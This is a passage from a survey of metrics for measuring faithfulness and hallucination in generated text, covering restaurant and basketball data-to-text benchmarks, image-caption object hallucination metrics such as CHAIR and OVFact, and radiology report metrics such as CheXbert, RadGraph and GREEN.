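Results were worse on real E2E texts. None of the trained checkers had an F1 score above about 24% at detecting whether a text contained an addition, and Dušek and Kasner's older entailment method did best with 32%. Human annotators also agreed little about additions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.10, compared with 1.00 when Juraska and Walker's reviewers checked slot errors. The labels for additions came from crowd workers, and Dušek and Kasner considered the competition's crowd ratings unreliable, so trained annotators would probably agree more. Even so, people can agree much more easily on whether a text gives the recorded price than on whether it says anything extra.

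### When the reference says more than the record

Many metrics avoid the mapping problem by comparing a generated text with a *reference*, a text that a person wrote from the same record. BLEU, the best known, counts short runs of words that the two share. This works badly when the reference departs from the record, as when the E2E worker added "Tuscan Beef" at £10.50. A system that sticks to the record then gets a lower score for omitting that detail.

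Bad references also affect systems during training. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019), the generator TGen missed about 179 slots on the E2E test set after training on the original data. After training on a version with corrected records, it missed fewer than one on average. Added slots fell only from 6.0 to 4.2. Omissions look like the main problem in these figures, which count an added fact only if the schema has a slot for it.

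Mahapatra and Garain measured how far references depart from records. They write the record out as a string of words s, take the reference r, and find the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If LCS is the length of that sequence, the divergence is

div(s, r) = 1 − LCS(s, r) / max(|s|, |r|),

where |s| and |r| are the lengths in words. For all six models they tested, texts were less consistent where divergence was higher, though the effect was weaker on E2E. The result is hard to interpret. The formula treats "by the river" for "riverside" as divergence, just like an invented price. At least one of the consistency metrics also compared the generated text with the reference instead of the record, so a perfectly faithful text could lose points simply because its reference was bad.

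PARENT, a metric that Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares generated text with both the reference and the record. For precision, a run of words gets full credit if it occurs in the reference. Otherwise, its credit depends on how well the record supports it, which in the simplest version is the share of its words that appear in the record. For recall, parts of the reference that the record doesn't support count for little. A system therefore loses almost nothing by omitting the Tuscan beef, and it can get credit for a recorded fact that the reference left out. But a system that writes "Tuscan Beef" still gets full credit for precision because the phrase matches the reference, even though the record doesn't support it.

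This may help explain a result from Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*. They compared T5-large, an older model fine-tuned on WebNLG, with newer models given only a prompt and three examples. T5-large had the highest PARENT score on the 2017 version of the data, 0.693 against 0.669 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. But an LLM judge that checked each text against its triples found faithfulness errors in 17.5% of T5-large's texts and 8.5% of Nemotron's. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write like the references, which still raises its PARENT score.

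### What large language models get wrong

Prompted language models make far fewer gross errors on these datasets than older fine-tuned ones. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six specialists examined texts for 100 WebNLG records. They found unsupported facts in 40% of the texts from a fine-tuned BART model and 5% of those from a prompted Llama 3.3. They found none in the output of a rule-based program, written by LLM agents, that can only fill in fixed sentence patterns.

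Priyanka and colleagues' human annotation gives a less flattering picture of the newer models. One researcher annotated texts from T5-large and Nemotron for the same 110 WebNLG records, and a second settled the disputed cases. T5-large had faithfulness errors in 14 texts and Nemotron in 9, a difference that could easily be chance. T5-large mostly garbled names or got relations wrong, while all nine of Nemotron's failures were plausible elaborations that the record didn't support.

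The LLM judges caught most of the wrong names and relations, which were T5-large's kind of error, but almost none of the unsupported elaborations, which were Nemotron's. In the sample, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash detected all ten wrong names and relations, and GLM-5.3-Flash detected eight. The judges flagged only one of the twelve unsupported elaborations across both systems. The large gap they found between the two systems therefore mostly reflects garbled names and wrong relations. On the full dataset, the judges did catch some elaborations that stretched a recorded relation, such as "official language" where the record has only "language".

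The sample is small, it covers only one prompted model, and the second researcher could see the judges' explanations, which may have made the judges look better than they are. If the pattern holds, most of the errors that good models still make are of the "popular with students" type. Slot aligners are not built to catch these errors, and the LLM judges in this study missed them too.

### Does inconsistency grow with model size?

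The title of Mahapatra, Roy and Garain's 2025 paper seems to say that larger models make many more errors. The paper's main finding is the opposite. Inconsistency generally *falls* as models grow, and "exponentially" describes the shape of the fall. The researchers fitted the curve

inconsistency = C·e^(βx) + D,

where x is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the level at which the curve flattens, and C and β are constants. In the cases with a good fit, β was between −1.8 and −0.6. The part of the inconsistency above D therefore halves with every 0.4 to 1.2 billion extra parameters, and little of it remains beyond 3 or 4 billion. The main alternative, a power law, would fall more gradually and leave more to gain from larger models.

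They fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters from three older families, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, on five datasets, including E2E, ViGGO and WebNLG. The exponential curve usually fitted better than the power law for Pythia and OPT. For BLOOM, which had only five models, both curves often failed the goodness-of-fit test.

Inconsistency rose with model size in some cases on E2E and ViGGO, when the models always chose the most probable wording instead of sampling. The researchers suggest that larger models may overfit these narrow datasets or reproduce errors in the training texts. Juraska and Walker's slot counts fit this explanation for E2E. When they moved from a T5 model with 60 million parameters to one with 220 million, the slot error rate rose from 1.60% to 1.85% with the simplest decoding method, and from 2.85% to 3.94% with a wider search for probable wording. On ViGGO, whose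 texts are cleaner, the larger T5 model made fewer errors with both methods.

The plateau at 3 or 4 billion parameters is weak evidence about current systems. The study included no prompted models, and Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion parameters. The inconsistency scores also came from four automatic metrics with no human check. If a metric wrongly marks a fixed share of faithful texts as inconsistent, the curve will flatten at that share however good the models become.

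## Errors a schema cannot express: the basketball reports

The texts in E2E, ViGGO and WebNLG are a sentence or two long and mostly restate single facts. A report of a basketball game runs to several hundred words, and its writer also compares the teams, adds up scores and judges how well the players did. Few of these comparisons, totals and judgments match a single table entry. Basketball reports also provide the best-documented test of a schema-based metric, because researchers compared its results with careful human fact-checking of the same texts.

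### RotoWire and the extraction metric

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a collection of about 4,900 professionally written reports of NBA games, with an average length of 337 words. Each report comes with tables of the game's statistics, which hold 628 records on average. There are 39 types of record, such as a player's rebounds or a team's points in the first quarter, and each record is in effect a triple, such as (Russell Westbrook, points, 50).

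Instead of writing rules by hand, as the developers of slot aligners do, Wiseman and colleagues trained a program to extract triples from a report:

1. In each sentence, the program finds every player, team or city and every number, and pairs them up. One such pair is "Miami Heat" and "95".
2. A classifier predicts how the two are related. It chooses one of the 39 types, here "points", or "none".
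3. The program looks up the resulting triple, (Miami Heat, points, 95), in the game's tables.

The score is the share of extracted triples that the tables contain. On reports it had not seen in training, the extractor classified over 90% of pairs correctly but found only about 60% of the relations that the records supported. Human-written reports scored 92%, and the best neural system scored 71%.

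A simple template program got the highest score, 99%. It filled in a sentence about the result and six sentences about the top scorers, then ended every report by saying that one team would play its next game at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other would travel to play the Bulls. This was almost always false, but it did not lower the program's score because the sentence contains no number and the schema has no record type for future games.

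Wiseman and colleagues also asked people to count the supported and contradicted facts in sentences from 20 games, and the results broadly agreed with the metric. But the raters compared the sentences with the same tables, so their counts are evidence that the extractor works reasonably well within the schema, not that the schema covers what matters in a report.

### What careful readers found

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) collected 21 reports, seven from each of three neural systems, and had three crowd workers check each report for errors of any kind. (This is Ehud Reiter, not the Reiter who described the closed-world assumption.) The workers first had to pass a test, and only four of 18 did. Checking one report cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

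The workers sorted the mistakes into six categories. A name error can involve a place or a day of the week as well as a person or team. A word error is any other wrong word, such as "out-scored" for a team that scored less. A context error is a statement that misleads because of the text around it. In one example, a passage about the Grizzlies' scorers continues "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", although Thomas played for the other team. A statement is "not checkable" if the information needed to check it is unavailable or would take too long to find.

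The researchers combined the three sets of marks by majority vote and counted 418 errors, about 20 per report. They then ran the extraction metric, which they had extended to cover days of the week and upcoming opponents.

| Type of error | Errors | Marked the same way by all three workers | Found by the metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 184 | 124 | 34% |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 39% |
| Word | 80 | 29 | 0 |
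| Context | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No majority on the type | 21 | 0 | not reported |

The metric scores zero on the other types of error because it can report only wrong numbers and names. It found about a quarter of all 418 errors. It also raised false alarms, as 43% of the number errors and 24% of the name errors it reported were not in the human list.

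Researchers had published scores above 90% on this metric, but the most accurate of the three systems averaged 15 errors per report. The score can be high despite these errors because it is the share of *extracted* triples that are correct. If the extractor skips a false statement, that statement isn't counted and doesn't lower the score.

The human annotators were also less consistent on errors outside the schema. All three agreed on about two thirds of the number errors but only 36% of the word errors. In most disagreements, one annotator had left the passage unmarked, and Thomson and Reiter thought this annotator had usually just missed the error.

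### Double-doubles, half-time scores and two-game totals

Three of Thomson and Reiter's examples show how a false statement gets past the metric.

A player has a *double-double* if he reaches ten or more in exactly two of points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks. The tables contain all five numbers but no record called "double-double", and the phrase contains no number to extract. The three systems almost always used the term wrongly.

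Another report had the Raptors "out-scoring the Heat 64-52 in the first half alone". The tables give points per quarter and for the whole game, so checking a half-time score means adding two quarters. The extractor can't do that, and its training probably taught it to ignore such scores. Wiseman and colleagues labelled each pair of an entity and a number in the training reports with a record type if the tables contained that pair, and with "none" otherwise, so correct half-time scores in human-written reports would usually have been labelled "none".

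The last example credits Hassan Whiteside with 37 points over two games, but he scored 33. The tables cover only one game, so neither the system that wrote the report nor the metric had the other game's figures.

A programmer could fix the first two cases by calculating half-time scores and double-doubles from the tables and adding them as new record types. The list of derived facts would grow long, since reporters also write about winning runs, largest leads, season bests and the only other player to reach double figures, but each has a definite answer. Checking the Whiteside claim requires data from another game. Checking a "strong" first half requires deciding what counts as strong, which extra columns in the table would not settle.

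### Untrue, or only absent from the data?

Thomson and Reiter told their workers to mark statements that were untrue, whether or not the system's data covered them. One report included the claim that the Suns would play their next game away to the Boston Celtics. The system had no fixture list and had made this up, but the workers would not have marked it as an error if it happened to be true.

In this report's terms, the 418 errors are therefore failures of factuality, not faithfulness. Thomson and Reiter gave three reasons for their choice:

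- Readers want to know whether a report is true.
- Annotators who follow basketball can use their own knowledge and any website, without checking whether a true statement also appears in the input.
- Different systems receive different inputs, so marking what is "not in the data" would require a separate display for each.

They also showed how harsh the not-in-the-data rule can be. Suppose the data records that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home but doesn't name the city. Under this rule, placing the game in Memphis always counts as an error, even though it will nearly always be correct, since the league plays only a few games outside the home team's city.

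The argument for that rule is that a system that invents fixtures will keep inventing them, and a developer who wants to fix this needs to count every invention, including those that happen to be true. The rule also makes the result independent of how much the annotators know or can look up.

The choice probably made little difference for these systems, because they usually got the next opponent and the day wrong. It matters more for a language model whose training data covers the season, because the model can add true details that its input lacks. A later study, *Input Matters* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2025), used only games played after the release of the models it tested. It also moved towards the stricter rule, marking a phrase such as "third straight victory" as not checkable even though other sources could have confirmed or refuted it.

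### The 2021 shared task

Fact-checking by three people is too expensive for routine use, so Thomson and Reiter organised a competition to find cheaper methods, described in *Generation Challenges* (2021). They gave entrants 60 annotated reports to develop their methods on, then tested the methods on 30 others, which contained 622 mistakes. Recall is the share of those mistakes that an entry found, and precision is the share of its reported mistakes that were real.

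| Entry | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laval University, program plus one person | 84% | 88% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, program only | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% |

The best fully automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, turned the tables into sentences, rather than turning the report into triples as is usual. Its rule-based generator also wrote sentences for facts that it could derive from the data. For each sentence of a report, the system selected the generated sentences closest in meaning, and a language model trained on real and artificial errors marked the words that conflicted with those sentences. This is close to the entailment method of Dušek and Kasner, but it identifies the faulty words instead of giving one result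 for the whole text.

The entry found 78% of number errors and 75% of name errors, roughly twice the extraction metric's figures on the earlier reports. It also found 51% of word errors. It found none of the statements the annotators marked as not checkable. It also found no context errors, which is unsurprising because it reads one sentence at a time.

The Laval program highlighted suspicious passages, and one person then made the final decisions. The person's review greatly improved the results overall, but not for uncheckable statements. The program alone flagged half of those, with four false alarms for every correct flag. After the review, the entry found only 24% of them.

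No automatic entry caught 84 of the 622 mistakes. Thomson and Reiter sorted them by the kind of sentence in which they occurred:

| Kind of sentence | Missed mistakes | Example or explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple statement | 27 | One player's statistics under another player's name |
| Comparison of the teams | 26 | "Out-scoring the Kings 28-28" in the first quarter |
| "Only other" | 14 | "The only other Net to reach double figures" |
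| Data from outside the game | 11 | An average over earlier games, or the next fixture |
| Group of players | 6 | Wrongly describing players as a duo |

To verify one of the "only other" sentences, a checker has to confirm that the player was a Net and reached double figures, find every other Net who did, and make sure the report has already mentioned all of them. The last step requires the text as well as the table.

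Eighty-four is a low estimate of the mistakes that automatic checking missed. It includes only those that every program missed, and some of the programs flagged a lot of correct text. The best single program missed about 190 mistakes.

### Do the hard errors grow as a share?

The 84 mistakes are only 14% of the total, but Thomson and Reiter warned that this share could rise as systems learn to avoid simple errors. Suppose a better system made 90% fewer of the mistakes that at least one program could catch, and just as many of the others. It would make 54 mistakes that the programs could catch and 84 that they could not. The programs would together miss 61% of its mistakes instead of 14%, so they would be much worse at measuring its remaining errors even though the system was much more accurate.

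Sundararajan and colleagues' study gives some idea of whether this has happened. They marked 3,312 errors by hand in 180 summaries of NBA games, written by the open models Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The next table compares these errors with those in the 60 reports that the 2021 entrants received.

| Share of all errors | Older neural systems | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
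| Numbers and names | 65% | 58% | 45% |
| Words | 28% | 39% | 49% |
| Everything else | 7% | 3% | 6% |

The share of word errors went up for both models. Typical examples are a layup described as a pair of free throws, or a team said to have "tied the game" when it hadn't. Some of the rise comes from opinions such as "pivotal moment", which the annotators marked as a separate category. Without these, word errors are still 34% of Llama's total and 39% of Qwen's.

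This fits the warning, but the comparison is rough because the newer models summarised a log of more than 450 plays instead of a table of totals, which gave them far more actions to misdescribe. Simple errors also persist, with wrong numbers alone making up 42% of Llama's errors. Both models made just over two errors per 100 words when the log was in JSON, a structured data format, compared with six or seven when it was written as plain descriptions.

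### Language models as annotators

A large language model can find errors without the extractor or the schema. It receives the data, the text and a list of error categories, and returns each faulty passage, or *span*, with a category and a reason. The categories usually include "not checkable", so the model can flag a claim that no field in the data covers.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared six such judges on 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports with crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score for the overlap between marked characters, where 1 means identical marks. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.33, or 0.46 if the category didn't have to match.

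People don't agree closely on this task either. When seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts, their average agreement was 0.44. Even in translation, which has a longer tradition of marking error spans, human annotators reached at most 0.51 with each other, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). In most cases, the strongest judges in Kasner and colleagues' test agreed with the crowd workers about as well as the crowd workers agreed with each other.

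The researchers checked 108 of the models' marks and 108 of the crowd workers', and judged 52 of the models' and 49 of the crowd workers' fully correct. The models' sample contained equal numbers from every category, so it over-represents the rare ones and isn't an estimate of overall accuracy. Some of the models' mistakes were matters of convention, such as marking rounded values as errors. Others were misreadings, such as wrongly reporting that the data had no wind speeds.

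The instructions in this study separated "not checkable" statements, which count as errors, from subjective descriptions, which annotators were told to ignore. They gave "both teams display aggressive play" as an example of the first and "a lightweight smartphone" as an example of the second. Under these instructions "popular with students" should count as an error and "a lovely restaurant" should not, but many phrases fall between the two.

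More recent judges still differ over this category. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, had GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro mark errors in texts about weather, phones, ice hockey, statistical charts and general topics. Across the full set of texts, the correlation between the two judges' error counts for each text was 0.68 for contradictions of the data and only 0.26 for uncheckable statements. On a subset of 240 texts, they marked the following numbers of spans:

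| Category | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect fact | 284 | 371 |
| Not checkable | 80 | 25 |
| Misleading | 35 | 95 |
| Other | 53 | 75 |

The researchers used GPT-5.1's marks to choose these texts so that each category would appear, which inflates GPT-5.1's count of uncheckable statements relative to Gemini's. Even so, the two judges differed widely on weather forecasts. GPT-5.1 marked 20 statements as not checkable and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as not checkable and 57 as misleading. An evaluator who reported only unsupported additions would get very different results from the two judges.

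The category itself may not be the main problem. Three researchers also annotated the 240 texts, and their counts of uncheckable statements per text agreed almost as well as their counts of incorrect facts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 and 0.55, respectively). They barely agreed on what was misleading.

The judges' differences largely cancel out when averaged over many texts. When Song and colleagues compared systems by their average counts, the correlation between GPT-5.1 and Gemini rose to 0.83 for uncheckable statements and 0.94 for incorrect facts. They also report a correlation above 0.90 between GPT-5.1's ratings of the systems and the human annotators' ratings, but this holds for only three of the five subjects. The correlations for the other two are 0.83 and 0.73, and each figure is based on only four systems. These judges may be good enough to rank systems that differ widely. The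 correlations don't show that a judge and a person marked the same errors, because two annotators can find the same number of mistakes in different places.

Direct tests, however, suggest that judges miss many errors. In Kasner and colleagues' test, o3-mini's marks covered about 40% of what the crowd workers had marked, even when the category could differ. Priyanka and colleagues' judges missed nearly all the unsupported elaborations, even in much shorter texts. A missing fact also has no words to highlight, so marking spans can't reveal omissions, which a slot aligner routinely counts.

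Some of the apparent misses and false alarms are mistakes in the human labels. The passages that Kasner and colleagues' models marked correctly overlapped only 51% with the crowd workers' marks, again ignoring categories, so the workers had missed many real errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports a similar problem in RAGTruth, a widely used set of summaries, answers and business descriptions with human-marked errors. Revised labels added 3,540 error spans, including at least one in each of 676 texts that the original annotators had marked as error-free. In one case, the source gave a total of 100 people, but the text had "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the text presented a tentative legal argument as settled fact. Under the original labels, a judge that caught either error would have been penalized for a false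 alarm.

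## Fixed label lists for image captions and radiology reports

The basketball studies compared one schema with careful human reading. Image captions and chest X-ray reports allow a more gradual comparison, because researchers have scored both with short lists of labels, then larger vocabularies, and then language models that need no list. In both fields, a text is faithful if the source image supports its claims.

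### CHAIR and its 80 objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, a metric that counts objects mentioned in a caption but absent from the picture. It has two versions, one per object and one per caption:

CHAIR-i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Lower scores are better on both measures. "Objects" means the 80 types, such as people, dogs and dining tables, that annotators have labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs. A program makes each word of the caption singular and looks it up in a synonym list, which maps "player" to "person", for example. The program handles two-word names separately, so that a hot dog doesn't count as a dog.

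The program also needs a list of which of the 80 objects are in the photograph. It combines MSCOCO's labels with the objects people mentioned in their own captions of the image, because each source is incomplete. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "table", and people leave many visible objects out of their captions. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, the measured hallucination rate went up because more correct mentions had no match in the list.

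One model captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The program finds three listed objects in the caption: a person, a cell phone and a bench. The photograph has no bench, so the caption's CHAIR-i is 1/3 and its CHAIR-s is 1. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0 on both. CIDEr, a standard metric based on similarity to human captions, gave the caption with the bench a higher score, 0.87 compared with 0.54.

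CHAIR therefore detects an error that the older metric rewarded. But if the first model had invented a guitar instead of a bench, both CHAIR scores would have been 0, because guitars are not on the list.

Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions of 500 images from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.28, and adding CHAIR-s raised it to 0.32. The gain is small, but the raters were scoring overall preference, not just faithfulness.

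### Wider vocabularies for captions

The list covers a smaller share of the objects as captions get longer and more detailed. In *OVFact*, Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) marked the objects in two sets of 100 human-written descriptions. CHAIR's word matching found 28% of the objects in the shorter descriptions and 2% in the longer ones, while a language model found 97% in both. Some of the shortfall probably comes from crude matching rather than the list itself, since a version that first identified the nouns found 58% and 79%.

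Three later metrics drop the fixed list, each in a different way:

| Metric | How it finds objects in the caption | What it checks them against | Measures omissions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHAIR | Word list with synonyms | MSCOCO labels and human captions | No |
| OpenCHAIR | Parser that picks out concrete nouns | The text from which an image generator drew the picture | No |
| ALOHa | Language model | Human captions and automatically detected objects | No |
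| OVFact | Language model | The image itself, using detection tools | Yes |

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) introduced **OpenCHAIR** in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*. They had a language model write about 5,000 captions with varied objects, and an image generator draw a picture for each. A captioning model then describes the picture, and a language model judges whether an image with the original caption would contain each object in the description. The benchmark covers about 2,400 types of object, 22% of which appear only once.

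In one example, the original text is "A child playing the drums" and the model's caption is "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR finds no error, because it treats "man" and "child" as synonyms for "person" and "guitar" isn't on its list. OpenCHAIR counts both "man" and "guitar" as hallucinations. Coarse synonyms also hide errors about objects that are on the list. For example, CHAIR accepts a caption that calls a goose a duck, because it treats both words as synonyms for "bird".

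Ben-Kish and colleagues checked more than 400 verdicts each from OpenCHAIR and CHAIR by hand, using captions from four models. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on real objects and on hallucinated ones. OpenCHAIR scored between 93% and 95%, and CHAIR between 77% and 90%, so CHAIR makes a fair number of mistakes even on the objects it covers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because the researchers tested each metric on its own images.

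**ALOHa** (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lists the objects in the caption and in the human reference captions, and a detector adds objects it finds in the image to the reference list. A second model turns each name into a vector, so that "wolf" is closer to "dog" than "potato" is. An algorithm then pairs each object in the caption with a different reference object to maximize the total similarity. An object with a poor match is probably a hallucination, and the similarity of the worst match becomes the score for the whole caption. ALOHa also does not penalize a caption for hedged mentions of absent objects, such as "possibly a Frisbee" when there is no Frisbee.

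Petryk and colleagues measured how often each metric pointed to a hallucinated object in captions that had an error:

| Test captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One MSCOCO object swapped for a similar one | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| One object swapped, in images with more varied objects | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| Errors marked by experts, including wrong verbs and relations | 6.7% | 20.3% |

CHAIR did about twice as well as ALOHa when the errors were swaps between listed objects, but about a third as well on the other two tests. ALOHa still did poorly in the last row, partly because it checks only objects and some of these errors were about other things.

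**OVFact** needs no human captions. Two image-analysis models search the picture for each object that the caption mentions. One detects individual things and the other outlines regions such as sky or water. If C is the set of objects mentioned and G the set that either model finds,

precision = |G| / |C|.

To compute recall, OVFact takes a set of objects that the caption should cover and matches each one to the most similar object in the caption. Recall is the average of these similarities, and F1 combines it with precision. A caption can therefore get partial credit for naming something related to an object it left out.

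On detailed captions from four models, OVFact's precision agreed with human judgments 72.1% of the time and its recall 80.7%. ALOHa agreed 48.6% of the time, even though it used human captions. Wysoczańska and colleagues did not include CHAIR in this comparison.

### New sources of error

Each replacement for CHAIR covers some of what CHAIR misses but introduces new errors. Finding the objects is now easier than matching them. GPT-3.5 made mistakes on about 3% of objects in Petryk and colleagues' test, but ALOHa gave a high score to an electric guitar that wasn't in the image because the reference mentioned an acoustic one. Without human captions, ALOHa had only a short list of detected objects to match against, and in one case it paired "sunglasses" with "cell phone".

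OVFact relies on image tools that found only 72% of the objects in the most detailed human descriptions. If those descriptions are accurate, an equally detailed caption with no errors would have a precision of about 0.72. The tools are especially likely to miss small, distant or partly hidden objects, so a model that describes these correctly could score lower than one that mentions only obvious objects.

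OpenCHAIR has the missing-record problem. An image generator often draws things that the original text doesn't mention, and OpenCHAIR counts it as an error when a model correctly describes one of them.

OVFact needs the set R to compute recall. When no reliable human description exists, it gets R by searching the image for 2,792 concepts taken from existing datasets. It can check any object that a caption mentions, but in that case it uses that fixed list to identify what the caption left out.

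The newer metrics are also harder to reproduce. Petryk and colleagues warn that a commercial language model can change or disappear without notice. When they switched to an open model, ALOHa's average precision at spotting faulty captions fell from 48.6% to 38.7%, not far above the 33.8% of a trivial baseline.

### Does the ranking of methods hold?

CHAIR is still in regular use. *VIGOR* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used the 2018 formulas to test a new way of reducing hallucinations on 500 MSCOCO images. CHAIR's continued use would do little harm if a wider vocabulary only changed every method's score by the same proportion.

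*AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. It compares the model's ordinary output with its output under four methods that adjust how much it attends to the image or to its own earlier words.

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | OpenCHAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 49.0% | 13.3% | 29.2% |
| PAI | 31.8% | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| HGAI | 31.4% | 6.9% | 26.1% |
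| IAT | 29.8% | 9.0% | 25.4% |
| AdaIAT | 31.4% | 8.3% | 25.2% |

Every correction method scores better than no correction in all three columns, but the best method depends on the metric. HGAI and PAI have the lowest CHAIR-i, while AdaIAT and IAT have the lowest OpenCHAIR rate. The benefit is also much smaller on the open benchmark. AdaIAT reduced CHAIR-i by more than a third but the OpenCHAIR rate by only about 14%.

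CHAIR and OpenCHAIR differ in their images as well as their vocabularies, since CHAIR uses photographs and OpenCHAIR uses generated images. The four methods' CHAIR-s scores also differ by at most two points, or ten captions out of 500, so chance could explain much of the reordering.

Ben-Kish and colleagues compared their method, MOCHa, with TLC-A, an earlier method that targets the objects on CHAIR's list.

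| Model | CHAIR-i | OpenCHAIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP | 2.3% | 19.2% |
| BLIP with TLC-A | 1.9% | 19.2% |
| BLIP with MOCHa | 2.1% | 18.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 1.7% | 17.0% |
| BLIP-2 with TLC-A | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| BLIP-2 with MOCHa | 1.4% | 16.6% |

TLC-A scores best on CHAIR for both models but has no effect on OpenCHAIR, as one would expect from a method aimed at 80 objects. MOCHa's small lead calls for some caution because the same researchers designed both MOCHa and OpenCHAIR. A score based on a fixed list of labels can probably separate methods that differ widely, as long as none of them was built around the list.

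### Fourteen labels for a chest X-ray

A program that generates radiology reports usually writes the "findings" section, a paragraph or so on what the X-ray shows. Evaluators compare it with a radiologist's report, which stands in for the image.

The most common short list has 14 labels, including an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), support devices and "no finding". CheXbert is a language model trained to mark each label as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned in a report. The metric reduces these four values to yes or no and calculates an F1 score between the generated report and the real one.

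RadGraph has a much wider vocabulary. The model, trained on human annotations, extracts a graph of the anatomical parts and observations in a report and the relations between them, such as which part an observation applies to. The F1 score measures how much the graphs of the two reports overlap.

*LaB-RAG* (Song, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a patient who has a PICC, a thin tube that runs from a vein in the arm to the superior vena cava, the large vein above the heart. The paper's own report generator is also called LaB-RAG, and CXRMate is a competing one.

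| | Radiologist | LaB-RAG | CXRMate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device | PICC, tip in the upper vena cava | Catheter through the neck, tip in the lower vena cava | PICC, tip in the upper vena cava |
| Heart | Moderately enlarged | Moderate to severe enlargement | Enlarged but stable |
| Lung volumes | Relatively low | Low | Not mentioned |
| Comparison with an earlier scan | None | None | Yes |
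| CheXbert F1 | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Both generated reports score a perfect 1.0 on the labels, because all three reports are positive only for cardiomegaly and support devices. LaB-RAG named the wrong device and put its tip in the wrong place, but any device satisfies the label. CXRMate named the right device but left out the low lung volumes and added a comparison that the radiologist didn't make. The researchers judged that both reports had substantive errors that could affect how a doctor interprets them.

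The two metrics also ranked whole systems differently. LaB-RAG predicts the labels from the X-ray and gives them to a language model along with similar past reports. It had the best CheXbert score for findings but scored lower than its strongest competitors on RadGraph. None of the systems did well on RadGraph. The highest score was 0.25, which Yu and colleagues had earlier linked to about three major errors per report.

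### Counting errors the way radiologists do

Newer metrics ask a language model to compare the two reports and list the mistakes. GREEN, from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, uses a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from 100,000 examples annotated by GPT-4. It counts the findings that match and six types of error:

- a finding that the real report doesn't have
- a missing finding
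- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the real report doesn't make
- a missing comparison

It also separates errors that could change a patient's treatment from minor ones. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors),

or 0 if nothing matches. A report with five matched findings and two significant errors would score 5/7, or about 0.71.

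Ostmeier and colleagues tested several metrics on 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of items the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Metric | Kendall's tau with radiologists' error counts |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU (shared runs of words) | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.56 |
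| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 |
| GREEN's count of errors | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's count of errors | 0.79 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 |

RadCliQ is a weighted mix of word overlap, CheXbert and RadGraph, designed to predict how many errors radiologists would find in a report. In the comparison, RadGraph barely outperformed ROUGE-L, which uses no medical knowledge. The comparison leaves out CheXbert on its own, so it doesn't show how much moving from labels to a graph helped.

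The rise from 0.63 to 0.79 may overstate the advance, because both figures come from the same GREEN output. The radiologists' total includes minor errors, which the GREEN score ignores, and a raw count naturally tracks another raw count better than a ratio does. When two other radiologists chose between pairs of reports, the GREEN score agreed with them 62% of the time and the error count 57%. The error count no longer had an advantage, though the samples were too small to show which measure was better.

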